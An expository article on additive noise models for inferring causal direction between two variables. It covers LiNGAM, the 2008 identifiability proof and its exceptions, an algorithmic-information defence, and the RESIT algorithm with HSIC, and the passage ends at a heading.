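# Additive noise models and the RESIT method for inferring causal direction: how they work and where they fail

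## Why two variables alone do not show which is the cause, and the linear exception of 2006

In an additive noise model, the effect equals a function of the cause plus random noise that is independent of the cause. Researchers use the model in causal discovery, the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to work out from data which variables cause which. When X causes Y in this way, the data usually don't fit an additive noise model in which Y causes X, so measurements can indicate the direction without an experiment. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm based on this asymmetry, called RESIT, for regression with subsequent independence test. The method is most appealing when an experiment would be too expensive, unethical or physically impossible.

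### What it means that altitude causes temperature

A standard example comes from *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014). It uses German weather service records of the altitude and mean annual temperature (over the years 1961 to 1990) of 349 weather stations, which stand between sea level and 2,960 metres. Higher stations are colder, by very roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres. Everyone agrees that altitude is the cause, but only because they know what the two columns of numbers measure. Without the column headings, it would be hard to tell which variable is the cause.

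Mooij and colleagues illustrate the meaning of a causal claim with two imagined interventions. Lifting a thermometer straight up with a balloon lowers its reading, but heating the air around a weather station does not change the station's altitude. They define X as a cause of Y if forcing X to take one value rather than another changes the distribution of Y. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(Y | do(x)) differs from P(Y | do(x′)) for at least one pair of values x and x′. The definition compares whole distributions, so a variable that changes the spread of Y but not its average still counts as a cause. The intervention must also leave the rest of the system unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as replacing the equation that normally determines X with a constant and keeping every other equation.

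Observational data contain no interventions. They provide an estimate of the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of altitude and temperature occurs. We can use the joint distribution to compute conditional distributions, such as the distribution of altitude among stations whose mean temperature is below 2 degrees. These stations are at high altitudes. But cooling a station to 2 degrees would not change its altitude, so the conditional distribution of altitude differs from the interventional one.

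Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Altitude and temperature are clearly dependent, but dependence does not always mean that one variable simply causes the other. The two may influence each other through feedback, sample selection may have created the dependence, or they may share a common cause, called a confounder. For example, the number of breeding storks correlates with the number of human births across countries, and land area is an obvious candidate for the confounder. Latitude could be a confounder for the weather stations, because Germany's mountains are all in the south. Mooij and colleagues argue that it does not account for the pattern, since a warmer south would make the high stations warmer, and they are colder. The basic two-variable problem assumes that there are no confounders, selection or feedback,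 which leaves only X → Y and Y → X.

### Why independence tests cannot orient a single pair

Researchers usually draw causal hypotheses as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which variables are points, arrows run from causes to effects, and no path along the arrows returns to its start. The older algorithms for recovering a DAG from data use tests of conditional independence, which check whether two variables remain dependent among cases that share the same value of a third. These tests can reveal the direction of some arrows. If A and C both cause B and are otherwise unrelated, then A and C are independent overall but become dependent among cases with equal B. For example, if a car won't start, ruling out an empty battery makes other faults more likely. Except by coincidence, no other arrangement of arrows among the three variables produces this pattern, so an algorithm that detects it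 can orient both arrows.

Even with three variables, the tests often cannot determine the causal direction. The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent given B, and neither implies any other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Peters and colleagues quote the general rule, which Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1991: two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same "immoralities". An immorality is a place where two unconnected variables both point at a third.

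The rule implies that independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because both graphs connect the same two variables and neither has room for an immorality. With no third variable to condition on, the only available test is whether X and Y are independent, and they are dependent under both graphs. A larger sample does not help, because the limitation would remain even if the joint distribution were known perfectly. Wang and colleagues note that assumptions about the form of the relationship can separate graphs that independence tests cannot.

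### Any joint distribution can be written in both directions

Without further assumptions, the form of the relationship between two variables does not show which is the cause. Suppose Y is produced from X and noise N that is independent of X, so that Y = f(X, N). We can always find a function g and noise M, independent of Y, such that X = g(Y, M).

We can always write temperature Y as f(X, N), where X is altitude and N is noise independent of X. To construct N, we replace each station's temperature with its percentile among all stations at the same altitude, so a station warmer than 70% of them gets the value 0.7. At every altitude these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are independent of altitude. The function f then gives the temperature at percentile N for altitude X. In symbols, let F(y | x) be the conditional distribution function, the probability that Y is at most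 y when X equals x. Then N = F(Y | X), and f(x, n) is the value of y at which F(y | x) reaches n.

This recipe works whichever variable is the cause. Ranking each station's altitude among all stations with the same temperature gives X = g(Y, M), with M independent of Y. Mooij and colleagues prove that the construction works whenever the joint distribution has a positive density, and Wang and colleagues cite a more general version, the functional representation lemma.

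The two equations describe the observations equally well but predict different effects of interventions. Read as a causal mechanism, X = g(Y, M) implies that heating a weather station would move it down the mountain. No sample of observations can contradict that equation, so we can infer a direction from the data only if we restrict which functions are allowed or how the noise enters.

### The Gaussian tie

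The most familiar restriction is that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus noise. One worked case shows that this restriction alone is not enough to tell which variable is the cause.

Let X and N be independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 2X + N. Regression estimates the average of one variable at each value of another, and the residual is the variable's actual value minus that estimate. With unlimited data, regressing Y on X recovers the slope of 2 and leaves N as the residual, which is independent of X.

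Now regress in the backward direction, from the effect to the cause. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 = 5 and its covariance with X is 2, so the best line for predicting X from Y has slope 2/5 = 0.4. (Simply solving Y = 2X for X would give 0.5. The regression line is flatter because part of the variation in Y is noise.) The residual is

M = X − 0.4Y = X − 0.4(2X + N) = 0.2X − 0.4N.

The residual M = X − 0.4Y has variance 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, and its covariance with Y is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Least-squares regression always makes this covariance zero, but because M and Y are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance also means they are independent. So X = 0.4Y + M is also a linear model with independent Gaussian noise, and it generates the same joint distribution as Y = 2X + N. The quality of the fit does not distinguish the two directions either, since each regression explains 80% of the variance.

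The two models still give different results under intervention. If Y = 2X + N is the true mechanism, forcing Y to equal 5 leaves X with mean 0 and variance 1. If X = 0.4Y + M is the true mechanism, the same intervention changes the mean of X to 2 and reduces its variance to 0.2.

The tie has a geometric explanation. A scatter plot of X against N is a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Y and M measure positions in this cloud along two perpendicular directions, so they are independent. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so two models that agree on them cannot be distinguished from the data.

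### What changes when the noise is uniform

Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and uniform on [−1, 1] instead of Gaussian, so that every value in that interval is equally likely. The relationship is still linear, but the scatter plot of X against N is now a square, which does not look the same from every angle.

The forward direction, from cause to effect, works as before. At any value x of X, Y lies between x − 1 and x + 1, and the residual is uniform on [−1, 1] with variance 1/3. In the backward direction, when Y = y, both X and N = y − X must lie between −1 and 1. X is therefore uniform on an interval of length 2 − |y|, and its variance is (2 − |y|)²/12.

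| Value of Y | Possible values of X | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.02 |

The backward regression line is X = Y/2, which runs through the midpoint of each interval. Its residual, (X − N)/2, has zero covariance with Y, so a correlation test would not detect any dependence. But the residual does depend on Y. It ranges from −1 to 1 when Y is 0, and only from −0.25 to 0.25 when Y is 1.5, whereas independent noise would have the same range at every value of Y. Replacing the line with a nonlinear function would not remove this dependence, because subtracting a function of Y shifts each interval without changing its length.

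The percentile construction also applies to these data. It gives X = Y/2 + (2 − |Y|)(U − ½), with U uniform on [0, 1] and independent of Y. If Y had come first and this formula had produced X, the observations would be identical, and an analyst who trusted the additive model would name the wrong cause. The noise would have to shrink toward the edges of Y's range at exactly the rate that matches Y's triangular distribution. Mooij and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely, but they call this an empirical assumption and do not claim to know how unlikely they are.

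### The linear non-Gaussian model

Suppose Y = aX + N, where a is not zero and N is independent of X. A backward linear model X = bY + M, with M independent of Y, exists only if X and N are both Gaussian. If either has any other distribution, such as the uniform, a linear model with independent noise fits in only one direction. This is true of a uniform cause with Gaussian noise and of a Gaussian cause with uniform noise.

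Mooij and colleagues credit this result to Yutaka Kano and Shohei Shimizu (2003) and to *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006), which made the idea widely known. The 2006 paper credits the two-variable case to Yadolah Dodge and Valentin Rousson (2001) and to Shimizu and Kano. Its own contribution was to recover the whole DAG, with all its coefficients, for any number of variables. The model is known as LiNGAM.

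The two-variable result relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved separately in 1953. The theorem concerns two weighted sums of the same independent random variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian.

To apply it, assume that a backward model exists. Its residual is

M = X − bY = (1 − ab)X − bN,

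while Y = aX + N. Both are weighted sums of the independent variables X and N, and by assumption they are independent of each other. It remains to check the weights. If b were zero, M would equal X, which is correlated with Y. If ab were 1, M would be a multiple of N, which is also correlated with Y. Independence excludes both cases, so X and N have non-zero weights in both sums, and the theorem makes them both Gaussian. In the uniform example this gives the answer without any calculation of variances: X + N and X − N cannot be independent, because X and N are not Gaussian.

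Shimizu and colleagues turned the result into a method using independent component analysis, which recovers independent non-Gaussian signals from mixtures of them. With two variables, the signals are X and the noise, Y − aX. One recovered signal involves X alone and none involves Y alone, which identifies X as the cause. The technique fails on Gaussian signals because many different mixtures of them have the same joint distribution. Its search can also stop at a poor solution if it starts in a bad place. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, avoided this search problem by using ordinary regression. They proved that, under the LiNGAM assumptions, a variable has no cause among the others exactly when it is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. With two variables, the method regresses each on the other and chooses as the cause the one that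 is independent of the residuals when it is the predictor. The test has to detect dependence of any kind, because the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions.

An earlier method compares only the skewness (lopsidedness) of the two variables and takes the less skewed one to be the effect. It works because adding Gaussian noise to a non-Gaussian cause makes the effect more Gaussian than the cause. *Direction Dependence Analysis*, a paper on the website of the International Statistical Institute, credits Dodge and Rousson with showing that the cube of the correlation equals the skewness of the effect divided by the skewness of the cause. At a correlation of 0.8, the effect is only about half as skewed as its cause. The rule depends heavily on the noise being Gaussian, or at least symmetric. If the cause is Gaussian and the noise is skewed, the effect is more skewed than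 the cause and the rule picks the wrong variable, while a check of the residuals still picks the right one. Wiedermann and von Eye (2025) devote a book to this line of work.

LiNGAM identifies the causal direction only if the effects are linear, there are no unmeasured confounders and the noise is not Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues note that a poor fit can sometimes expose a false assumption, but that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions and only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. Linearity is a strong assumption for real data, but it is not always needed. In work first presented in 2008, Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proved that the direction can usually also be identified when the relationship is curved, even if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

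## The 2008 proof that additive noise usually reveals the direction

In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) replaced LiNGAM's linear function of the cause with almost any smooth function. They proved that the resulting joint distribution rarely fits an additive noise model in the backward direction.

### The model and the residual lemma

A joint distribution of X and Y satisfies an additive noise model (ANM) from X to Y if there is a function f such that

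Y = f(X) + N,

where the noise N is independent of X. The function may bend or turn back on itself, and the noise may have any distribution with a finite mean. However, that distribution must be the same at every value of X. For the weather stations, the average temperature may differ between 200 and 2,000 metres, but the scatter around the average must have the same spread and shape at both heights. Mooij and colleagues call an ANM identifiable when the joint distribution satisfies it in one direction and satisfies no ANM in the other.

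The definition allows any function f, but Mooij and colleagues give a lemma that makes it unnecessary to search through every function. Let E(Y | X) be the average of Y at each value of X, which is the curve that regression estimates. An ANM holds from X to Y exactly when the residual Y − E(Y | X) is independent of X.

The additive noise model Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X, holds exactly when the residual Y − E(Y | X) is independent of X. Suppose the model holds. The mean μ of N is then the same at every value of X, so E(Y | X) = f(X) + μ. The residual is therefore N − μ, which is independent of X. Conversely, if the residual is independent of X, the model holds with E(Y | X) as f and the residual as N. So if the residuals around the average curve E(Y | X) depend on X, no other curve will give residuals independent of X.

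In the review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) describes the same comparison using a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. If an identifiable ANM runs from X to Y, the dependence between X and Y − f(X) is zero, but no function g makes the dependence between Y and X − g(Y) zero. Ni separates this fact about the exact distribution from the task of estimating f and g from a sample, which the 2008 theorem does not address.

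### Two curves seen from the effect's side

Mooij and colleagues illustrate an identifiable model with Y = tanh(X) + N, where X is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and N is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. Tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs steeply around zero and levels off towards −1 on the left and 1 on the right. At each value of X, Y follows a bell curve of the same width, centred on tanh(X).

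In the backward direction, the shape of the distribution of X changes with Y. When Y = 0, the distribution is symmetric around zero. When Y = 1.5, the probability that X lies below zero is less than 1%, but large values of X remain plausible because tanh is almost flat there, so X = 2 and X = 3 produce nearly the same distribution of Y. The distribution of X is therefore lopsided, with a longer tail on the right. Shifting a symmetric distribution cannot make it lopsided, so no model X = g(Y) + M with M independent of Y fits these data. If we replaced tanh with a straight line, both directions would fit equally well, as in the linear Gaussian example.

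The asymmetry is easier to see with Y = X² + N, where X is symmetric around zero and the noise is small. X is close to −1 or 1 when Y is 1, and close to −2 or 2 when Y is 4. The average of X is zero at every value of Y, so the backward regression curve is a flat line and its residual is X itself. That residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, since its two clusters move apart as Y grows.

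Friedman and Nachman had pointed out in 2000 that functions that cannot be inverted, such as the square, give clues to the causal direction. Hoyer and colleagues showed that invertible curves such as x + x³ usually do too.

### The proof, step by step

The proof assumes that an ANM fits in both directions and works out what the cause's distribution would have to look like. It uses logarithms, which turn products of densities into sums. Let ξ be the log density of the cause X, ν the log density of the noise N, and π the log of the joint density. Because X and N are independent, the forward model gives

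π(x, y) = ν(y − f(x)) + ξ(x).

If a backward model X = g(Y) + M also holds, with ν̃ as the log density of M and η as the log density of Y, then

π(x, y) = ν̃(x − g(y)) + η(y).

Now differentiate the backward expression twice with respect to x, and once with respect to each variable. The term η(y) disappears from both results:

π_xx = ν̃″(x − g(y)) and π_xy = −ν̃″(x − g(y)) g′(y).

Dividing one by the other cancels the noise term and leaves π_xx / π_xy = −1/g′(y), which does not depend on x. So if a backward model exists, the ratio must stay the same when x varies and y is held fixed.

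The forward expression gives the same two derivatives in terms of f, ν and ξ:

π_xx = ν″(f′)² − ν′f″ + ξ″ and π_xy = −ν″f′.

Here ν and its derivatives are evaluated at y − f(x), and f and ξ at x. The ratio is therefore

π_xx / π_xy = −f′ + ν′f″/(ν″f′) − ξ″/(ν″f′).

For a backward model to exist, the derivative of this expression with respect to x must be zero. Taking the derivative, multiplying by ν″f′ and collecting terms gives the differential equation at the centre of the theorem:

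ξ‴ = ξ″(f″/f′ − ν‴f′/ν″) − 2ν″f″f′ + ν′f‴ + ν′ν‴f″f′/ν″ − ν′(f″)²/f′.

The equation must hold at every x and y where ν″f′ is not zero. We can check it in the linear Gaussian case. There f is a straight line, so f″ and f‴ are zero, and the noise is Gaussian, so ν is quadratic and ν‴ is zero. The right-hand side is then zero, so ξ‴ = 0. This means the log density of the cause is also quadratic, so the cause is Gaussian.

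### Why the solutions fill at most three dimensions

Suppose we know f and the noise distribution, and ask which distributions of the cause would make the model reversible. Choose one value of y and keep it fixed. The equation then has the form

ξ‴(x) = G(x) ξ″(x) + H(x),

where G and H are known functions. This is a first-order linear equation for ξ″. Its value at a single point x₀ determines it everywhere, much as an opening balance determines a bank account's whole history once we know the interest rates and deposits. Recovering ξ from ξ″ means integrating twice, which requires the values of ξ′ and ξ at x₀ as well. These three numbers determine the entire distribution of the cause.

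The set of candidates therefore lies in a space of at most three dimensions, whereas describing an arbitrary smooth log density takes infinitely many numbers. The set is even more restricted than this, because the total probability must be 1, which fixes one of the numbers, and the equation must also hold at all other values of y.

This is the sense in which additive noise "usually" reveals the direction. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (Enouen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2008 argument as a result about models in "general position", which allows for exceptions such as the linear Gaussian case, and extends it to effects with several causes. Counting dimensions does not give the probability that a real distribution is reversible or show how far a typical distribution is from being reversible. A distribution that is very close to reversible could look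 reversible in any sample of practical size.

### The conditions, and a counterexample without them

The theorem assumes that the densities are strictly positive everywhere and that all the functions, including the densities, are three times differentiable. The dimension count also requires some value of y for which ν″f′ is non-zero at all but countably many x. Peters and colleagues explain that this rules out, for example, a function that is constant over an interval or noise with a linear log density. The uniform variables in the earlier linear example fall outside the theorem because their density is zero beyond −1 and 1. Laplace noise does too, because its log density consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner. Models outside the theorem can still be irreversible, as the uniform example was, but showing this for the uniform example required a separate argument.

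Hoyer and colleagues give a counterexample to show why they require positive densities. In a simple version, X is uniform on two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The function f equals −1.5 on the left interval and 1.5 on the right, and the noise N is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The scatter plot of X and Y consists of two evenly filled squares, one in the lower left and one in the upper right. Swapping X and Y leaves the plot unchanged, so the same model fits backward. f changes only between the intervals, where there are no data. Hoyer and colleagues note that smooth densities can produce the same effect, so requiring smoothness alone would not exclude it.

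### Gaussian noise and functions that turn back

If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, a backward model exists only when f is a straight line. To see why, set ξ‴ and ν‴ to zero in the differential equation and write C for the constant ν″. Multiplying by f′ and rearranging gives

ν′ · (f′f‴ − (f″)²) = f″ · (2C(f′)² − ξ″).

For any x, we can choose y so that y − f(x) falls at the peak of the noise density, where ν′ is zero. Then either f″ is zero or (f′)² equals the constant ξ″/(2C). If the second case holds over a stretch of x, the slope of f is constant there, so f″ is again zero. Therefore f is linear.

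*On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012; first published in 2009) strengthened this result by showing that if the noise is Gaussian and a backward model exists, f must be linear and the cause must also be Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, ν′ is the only part of the differential equation that changes with y when x is fixed, so the terms multiplying it must cancel. This happens only if f is a line or an exponential curve. The exponential curve would require the density of the cause to grow without limit in one tail, which is impossible. So with Gaussian noise, the direction can be identified whenever f is nonlinear, whatever the distribution of the cause.

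They also show that, under the smoothness and positivity conditions, the model is always identifiable when the function is not injective, meaning that it takes the same value at two different points. Squaring is one example, since −2 and 2 both give 4. The positivity condition is essential, because the function in the two-squares counterexample is also not injective, as it takes the same value throughout each interval.

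### The five exceptional classes

The linear case shows how non-Gaussian exceptions arise. If f(x) = ax, the differential equation reduces to

ξ‴(x)/ξ″(x) = −a · ν‴(n)/ν″(n), where n = y − ax.

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on the noise value n. Since x and n can vary separately, both sides must equal the same constant. If the constant is zero, both log densities are quadratic, which gives the Gaussian tie. If it is not, each log density is the sum of an exponential term and a linear term. Zhang and Hyvärinen call such a distribution log-mix-lin-exp:

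log p(v) = c₁ exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, with c₁ < 0 and c₂c₃ > 0.

One tail of this density decays exponentially and the other decays much faster. The best-known member is the Gumbel distribution, often used to model extremes such as a river's highest level in a year.

Zhang and Hyvärinen then worked through the general case. They rewrote the differential equation as a sum of four products, each multiplying a function of the cause by a function of the noise, and examined every way the sum could be zero. They found that every non-identifiable ANM that meets the conditions belongs to one of five classes. They derived these classes for the post-nonlinear model, which also allows an invertible distortion of the effect, and an ANM is the special case with no distortion.

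| Class | Cause | Noise | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | Linear |
| II | Log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Linear |
| III | Exponential decay in at least one tail, but not log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Always rising or always falling, and levelling off at one end |
| IV | Generalized mixture of two exponentials | Log-mix-lin-exp | As in class III |
| V | Exponential decay in both tails | Generalized mixture of two exponentials | As in class III |

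A generalized mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to a power of c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃exp(c₄v). One example is the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. The table follows Zhang and Hyvärinen rather than Peters and colleagues, whose list swaps cause and noise in classes III to V and conflicts with their own worked example. The function is invertible in all five classes, so a non-injective function guarantees identifiability.

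Belonging to a class is necessary for a model to be reversible, but it is not sufficient. Hoyer and colleagues give an example from class II. Let X and N be independent Gumbel variables, each with density exp(−v − exp(−v)), and let Y = −X + N. The joint density is

p(x, y) = exp(−2x − y − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y))).

Let g(y) = log(1 + e^(−y)) and M = X − g(Y). In terms of Y and M, the joint density is the product of a logistic density for Y and the density exp(−2m − exp(−m)) for M. So M is independent of Y, and X = g(Y) + M is a valid backward model. This does not contradict LiNGAM, because g is nonlinear and LiNGAM excludes only a linear backward model.

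Suppose Y = aX + b + N, where the cause has log-mix-lin-exp parameters c₁ to c₄ and the noise has corresponding parameters γ₁ to γ₄. Peters and colleagues showed that a backward model exists if and only if c₂ = −aγ₂ and c₃ ≠ aγ₃. In the Gumbel example, a, c₂ and γ₂ are all −1, so the equality holds. Changing the slope from −1 to −1.1, or changing the model to Y = X + N, breaks the equality and makes the direction identifiable.

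Zhang and Hyvärinen also simulated classes II and V, adding distortions to the observed variables. They solved the class V equations numerically because the solutions generally have no formula in elementary functions. In both simulations, independence tests accepted both directions, as the theory predicts.

### The step from a one-way fit to a cause

According to the theorem, if an ANM from X to Y generated the data, there is usually no ANM from Y to X. An analyst needs to reason the other way, concluding that X is the cause because an ANM fits from X to Y and not from Y to X. The theorem would justify this conclusion if every causal mechanism had additive noise, but many do not.

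If Y causes X through a mechanism that is not additive, the data could still satisfy an ANM from X to Y. The percentile formula for the uniform example was such a case when read as a mechanism from Y to X. The theorem does not exclude this possibility, since it compares additive models only with each other. Ni notes that one observational distribution can support different conclusions under different model classes.

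Mooij and colleagues therefore state the inference separately, as the additive noise principle. If we know that either X causes Y or Y causes X, and the joint density satisfies an identifiable ANM from X to Y, then X is likely to be the cause. This is the empirical assumption mentioned earlier. They regard it as a special case of Occam's razor because it means choosing the direction with the simpler description.

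### A defence from algorithmic information

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, tried to show why a misleading fit would be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose the data satisfy an ANM from X to Y, but someone insists that Y is the cause. On that account, nature first drew Y from a distribution p(y) and then generated X through a mechanism p(x | y). Janzing and Steudel proved that the two would have to satisfy

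(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x | y) − (1/f′(x)) · ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x | y).

In the forward model, y enters the noise term directly and x enters it through f, so the second derivative of π with respect to y equals −π_xy/f′. Writing the joint density as p(x | y)p(y) and separating the two factors then gives the equation.

The right-hand side contains the mechanism and the slope of f, but not the distribution of Y. It has the same value at every x where f′ is not zero, so we need to evaluate it at only one point x₀. The mechanism and f′(x₀) therefore determine the curvature of log p(y) everywhere. One more number, the slope of log p(y) at some point, then determines the whole distribution of Y. If temperature caused altitude in this way, the mechanism that turned temperatures into altitudes would almost completely determine how common each temperature is.

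To measure this coincidence, Janzing and Steudel used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Two objects share algorithmic information when describing them together takes a shorter program than describing them separately. Janzing and Steudel compare this to two T-shirts from different companies with the same elaborate pattern. Nobody would believe that the designers had come up with it independently. For a distribution that satisfies an ANM from X to Y, they proved that

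I(p_Y : p_X|Y) ≥ K(p_Y) − K(y₀, ψ′(y₀)) − K(x₀, f′(x₀)),

up to a constant. Here K is complexity, I is shared algorithmic information, and ψ is log p(y). The last two terms are the cost of specifying two points and the slopes at those points. If the distribution of Y is complex, the shared information is nearly as large as the complexity itself.

The argument then relies on the postulate that when Y causes X, the distribution of Y shares no algorithmic information with the mechanism that produces X from Y. A large overlap is therefore evidence against Y as the cause. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) turns this into a rule for linear non-Gaussian models, which rejects Y as the cause when the data fit such a model from X to Y and the distribution of Y takes a long program to describe.

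The defence correctly favours neither direction in the Gaussian case. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, describing Y takes two numbers, its mean and its standard deviation, whether or not the mechanism p(x | y) is known. The mechanism therefore provides no useful information about Y, and neither direction looks suspicious.

The defence rests on an assumption about how nature works, so it does not prove the additive noise principle. The assumption is plausible when separate processes produce the cause and the mechanism, but less so if one has adapted to the other, for example through design or evolution. The argument also gives no probability of error, because Janzing and Steudel deliberately avoided assigning prior probabilities to distributions. The researcher must decide how much shared information is too much.

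The bound is also hard to apply. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Janzing and Steudel estimate how it grows for typical members of a family of distributions. The bound is weak when p(y) is simple, and many variables are roughly Gaussian or follow some other short formula. Janzing and Steudel reply that a distribution may look simple at a coarse scale and still have irregular details. But those details are hard to learn from a finite sample.

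Real data are also never exactly additive. Janzing and Steudel extended the bound to approximate ANMs, but they proved it only for variables with a finite number m of possible values, where m is prime and addition wraps around as on a clock. For continuous variables they argue from finer and finer binning. The finite theorem also tolerates very little departure from additivity. It requires the mutual information between the cause and the noise, a measure of their dependence, to be at most

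(β/2) · (εβ/4m³)²,

where β is a lower bound on the joint probabilities and ε is the precision of the description. With 11 possible values, β = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The error in estimating mutual information shrinks only in proportion to one over the sample size, so no realistic dataset could confirm that the condition holds. The condition may be much stricter than necessary, but no proof covers the moderate departures that are common in practice.

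### The simulations of 2008

Hoyer and colleagues also developed a procedure based on the theorem. They first tested whether X and Y were dependent. If so, they fitted a flexible curve in each direction by Gaussian process regression and tested whether the residuals were independent of the predictor, using a kernel measure called HSIC. They accepted a direction if the test did not reject independence. If both directions passed, they did not choose between them. If neither passed, they concluded that the true mechanism was more complex than an ANM.

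Hoyer and colleagues simulated two-variable data from Y = X + bX³ + N, where b controlled the curvature and b = 0 gave a straight line. To control the shape of the distributions, they drew X and N from a Gaussian and raised their absolute values to a power q, keeping the original signs. Setting q = 1 left them Gaussian. They ran 100 trials for each setting, each with 300 observations, and tested independence at the 2% significance level.

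In the LiNGAM setting (b = 0, q ≠ 1), the procedure found the correct direction once q was far enough from 1. With q = 1, it found the correct direction once the curve was sufficiently nonlinear, including for positive values of b, where the function always rises and so is invertible. Near the linear Gaussian case, the procedure could not separate the directions, even where the theorem guarantees that they differ.

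Another simulation had four variables, in which W caused X and Y, and both of those caused Z. The functions included a square, a square root and sines, and all the noise was uniform between −1 and 1. Hoyer and colleagues tested every possible DAG on 500 observations, and six passed. The simplest was the true graph, and the other five added unnecessary arrows to it. This result went beyond the theorem, which covers two variables and strictly positive densities. But testing every graph is feasible only up to about seven variables.

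### Geysers, shellfish and weather stations

The paper also reports results on three real datasets. Each p-value below is the estimated probability of finding at least as much dependence between predictor and residuals if the two were independent, so a small p-value is evidence against the ANM in the direction tested.

| Presumed cause and effect | Forward p-value | Backward p-value |
|---|---|---|
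| Length of an Old Faithful eruption → wait until the next one | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wait before an Old Faithful eruption → length of that eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Age of an abalone → length of its shell | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude of a weather station → mean temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Old Faithful is a geyser in Yellowstone National Park. The test accepted the direction from the length of an eruption to the wait that follows, which matches the order of events. The wait cannot have caused the eruption before it, but a common cause, such as conditions underground, could have affected both. When Hoyer and colleagues instead paired each wait with the eruption after it, the test rejected an ANM in both directions, even though the wait clearly came first.

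Researchers estimate the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, by counting rings in the shell. In a subsample of 500, the test accepted age as the cause of length and firmly rejected the reverse. Yet Hoyer and colleagues point out that the spread of lengths changes with age, which violates the ANM. The test did not detect this violation, so the forward p-value of 0.19 does not show that the model is correct. The inferred direction was right even though the assumption was only approximately true.

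The forward p-value for the altitude data is 0.017, which is below the 2% level that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations, so the same rule would have rejected both directions. They still counted the result as a success because the backward p-value is about two trillion times smaller. This means they compared the two directions without requiring the better one to pass a test. The three datasets cannot show how often such a comparison picks the wrong cause, because Hoyer and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

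## RESIT: regression followed by an independence test, 2009 to 2014

For the weather stations, Hoyer and colleagues chose the direction with the larger p-value, although neither direction passed the test they had used in their simulations. RESIT uses this kind of comparison as its rule. It treats the variable whose residuals depend least on the other variables as an effect, and repeats this step to put any number of variables in causal order. *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference* (Mooij, Janzing and colleagues, 2009) presented an early form of the algorithm. Peters and colleagues revised it, named it RESIT and proved that it finds the right graph under ideal conditions.

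### The two-variable procedure

With two variables, the procedure fits a regression in each direction, as Hoyer and colleagues did, and measures how strongly each set of residuals depends on its input. It then chooses the direction with the weaker dependence, even if that direction would fail an independence test. The size of the residuals doesn't affect the choice, because a regression can predict badly and still leave residuals that are independent of its input. Some versions, such as the one in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (2021), fit the curves on one part of the data and measure the dependence on the rest.

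### HSIC

As with LiNGAM, the comparison needs a measure that detects every kind of dependence. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one has zero covariance with every bounded function of the other. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) used this idea to define the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which combines the covariances of a very large family of functions into a single number.

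A kernel determines which functions belong to the family. It is a formula for the similarity of two values, and the most common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/σ²),

which equals 1 when the values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Mathematically, the kernel replaces each value with an infinitely long list of features, and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of one variable and every feature of the other. With Gaussian kernels and variables of bounded range, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

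We never have to write down the features, because the similarities are enough to estimate HSIC from n observations:

HSIC = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

K is the n × n table of similarities between the inputs, and L is the same table for the residuals. H is the matrix with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Multiplying K by H on both sides centres it by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average. The trace is the sum, over all pairs of observations, of the centred similarity of their inputs times the centred similarity of their residuals. In 2009 Mooij and colleagues divided by n² instead of (n − 1)², which hardly matters in a large sample.

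### Four points worked by hand

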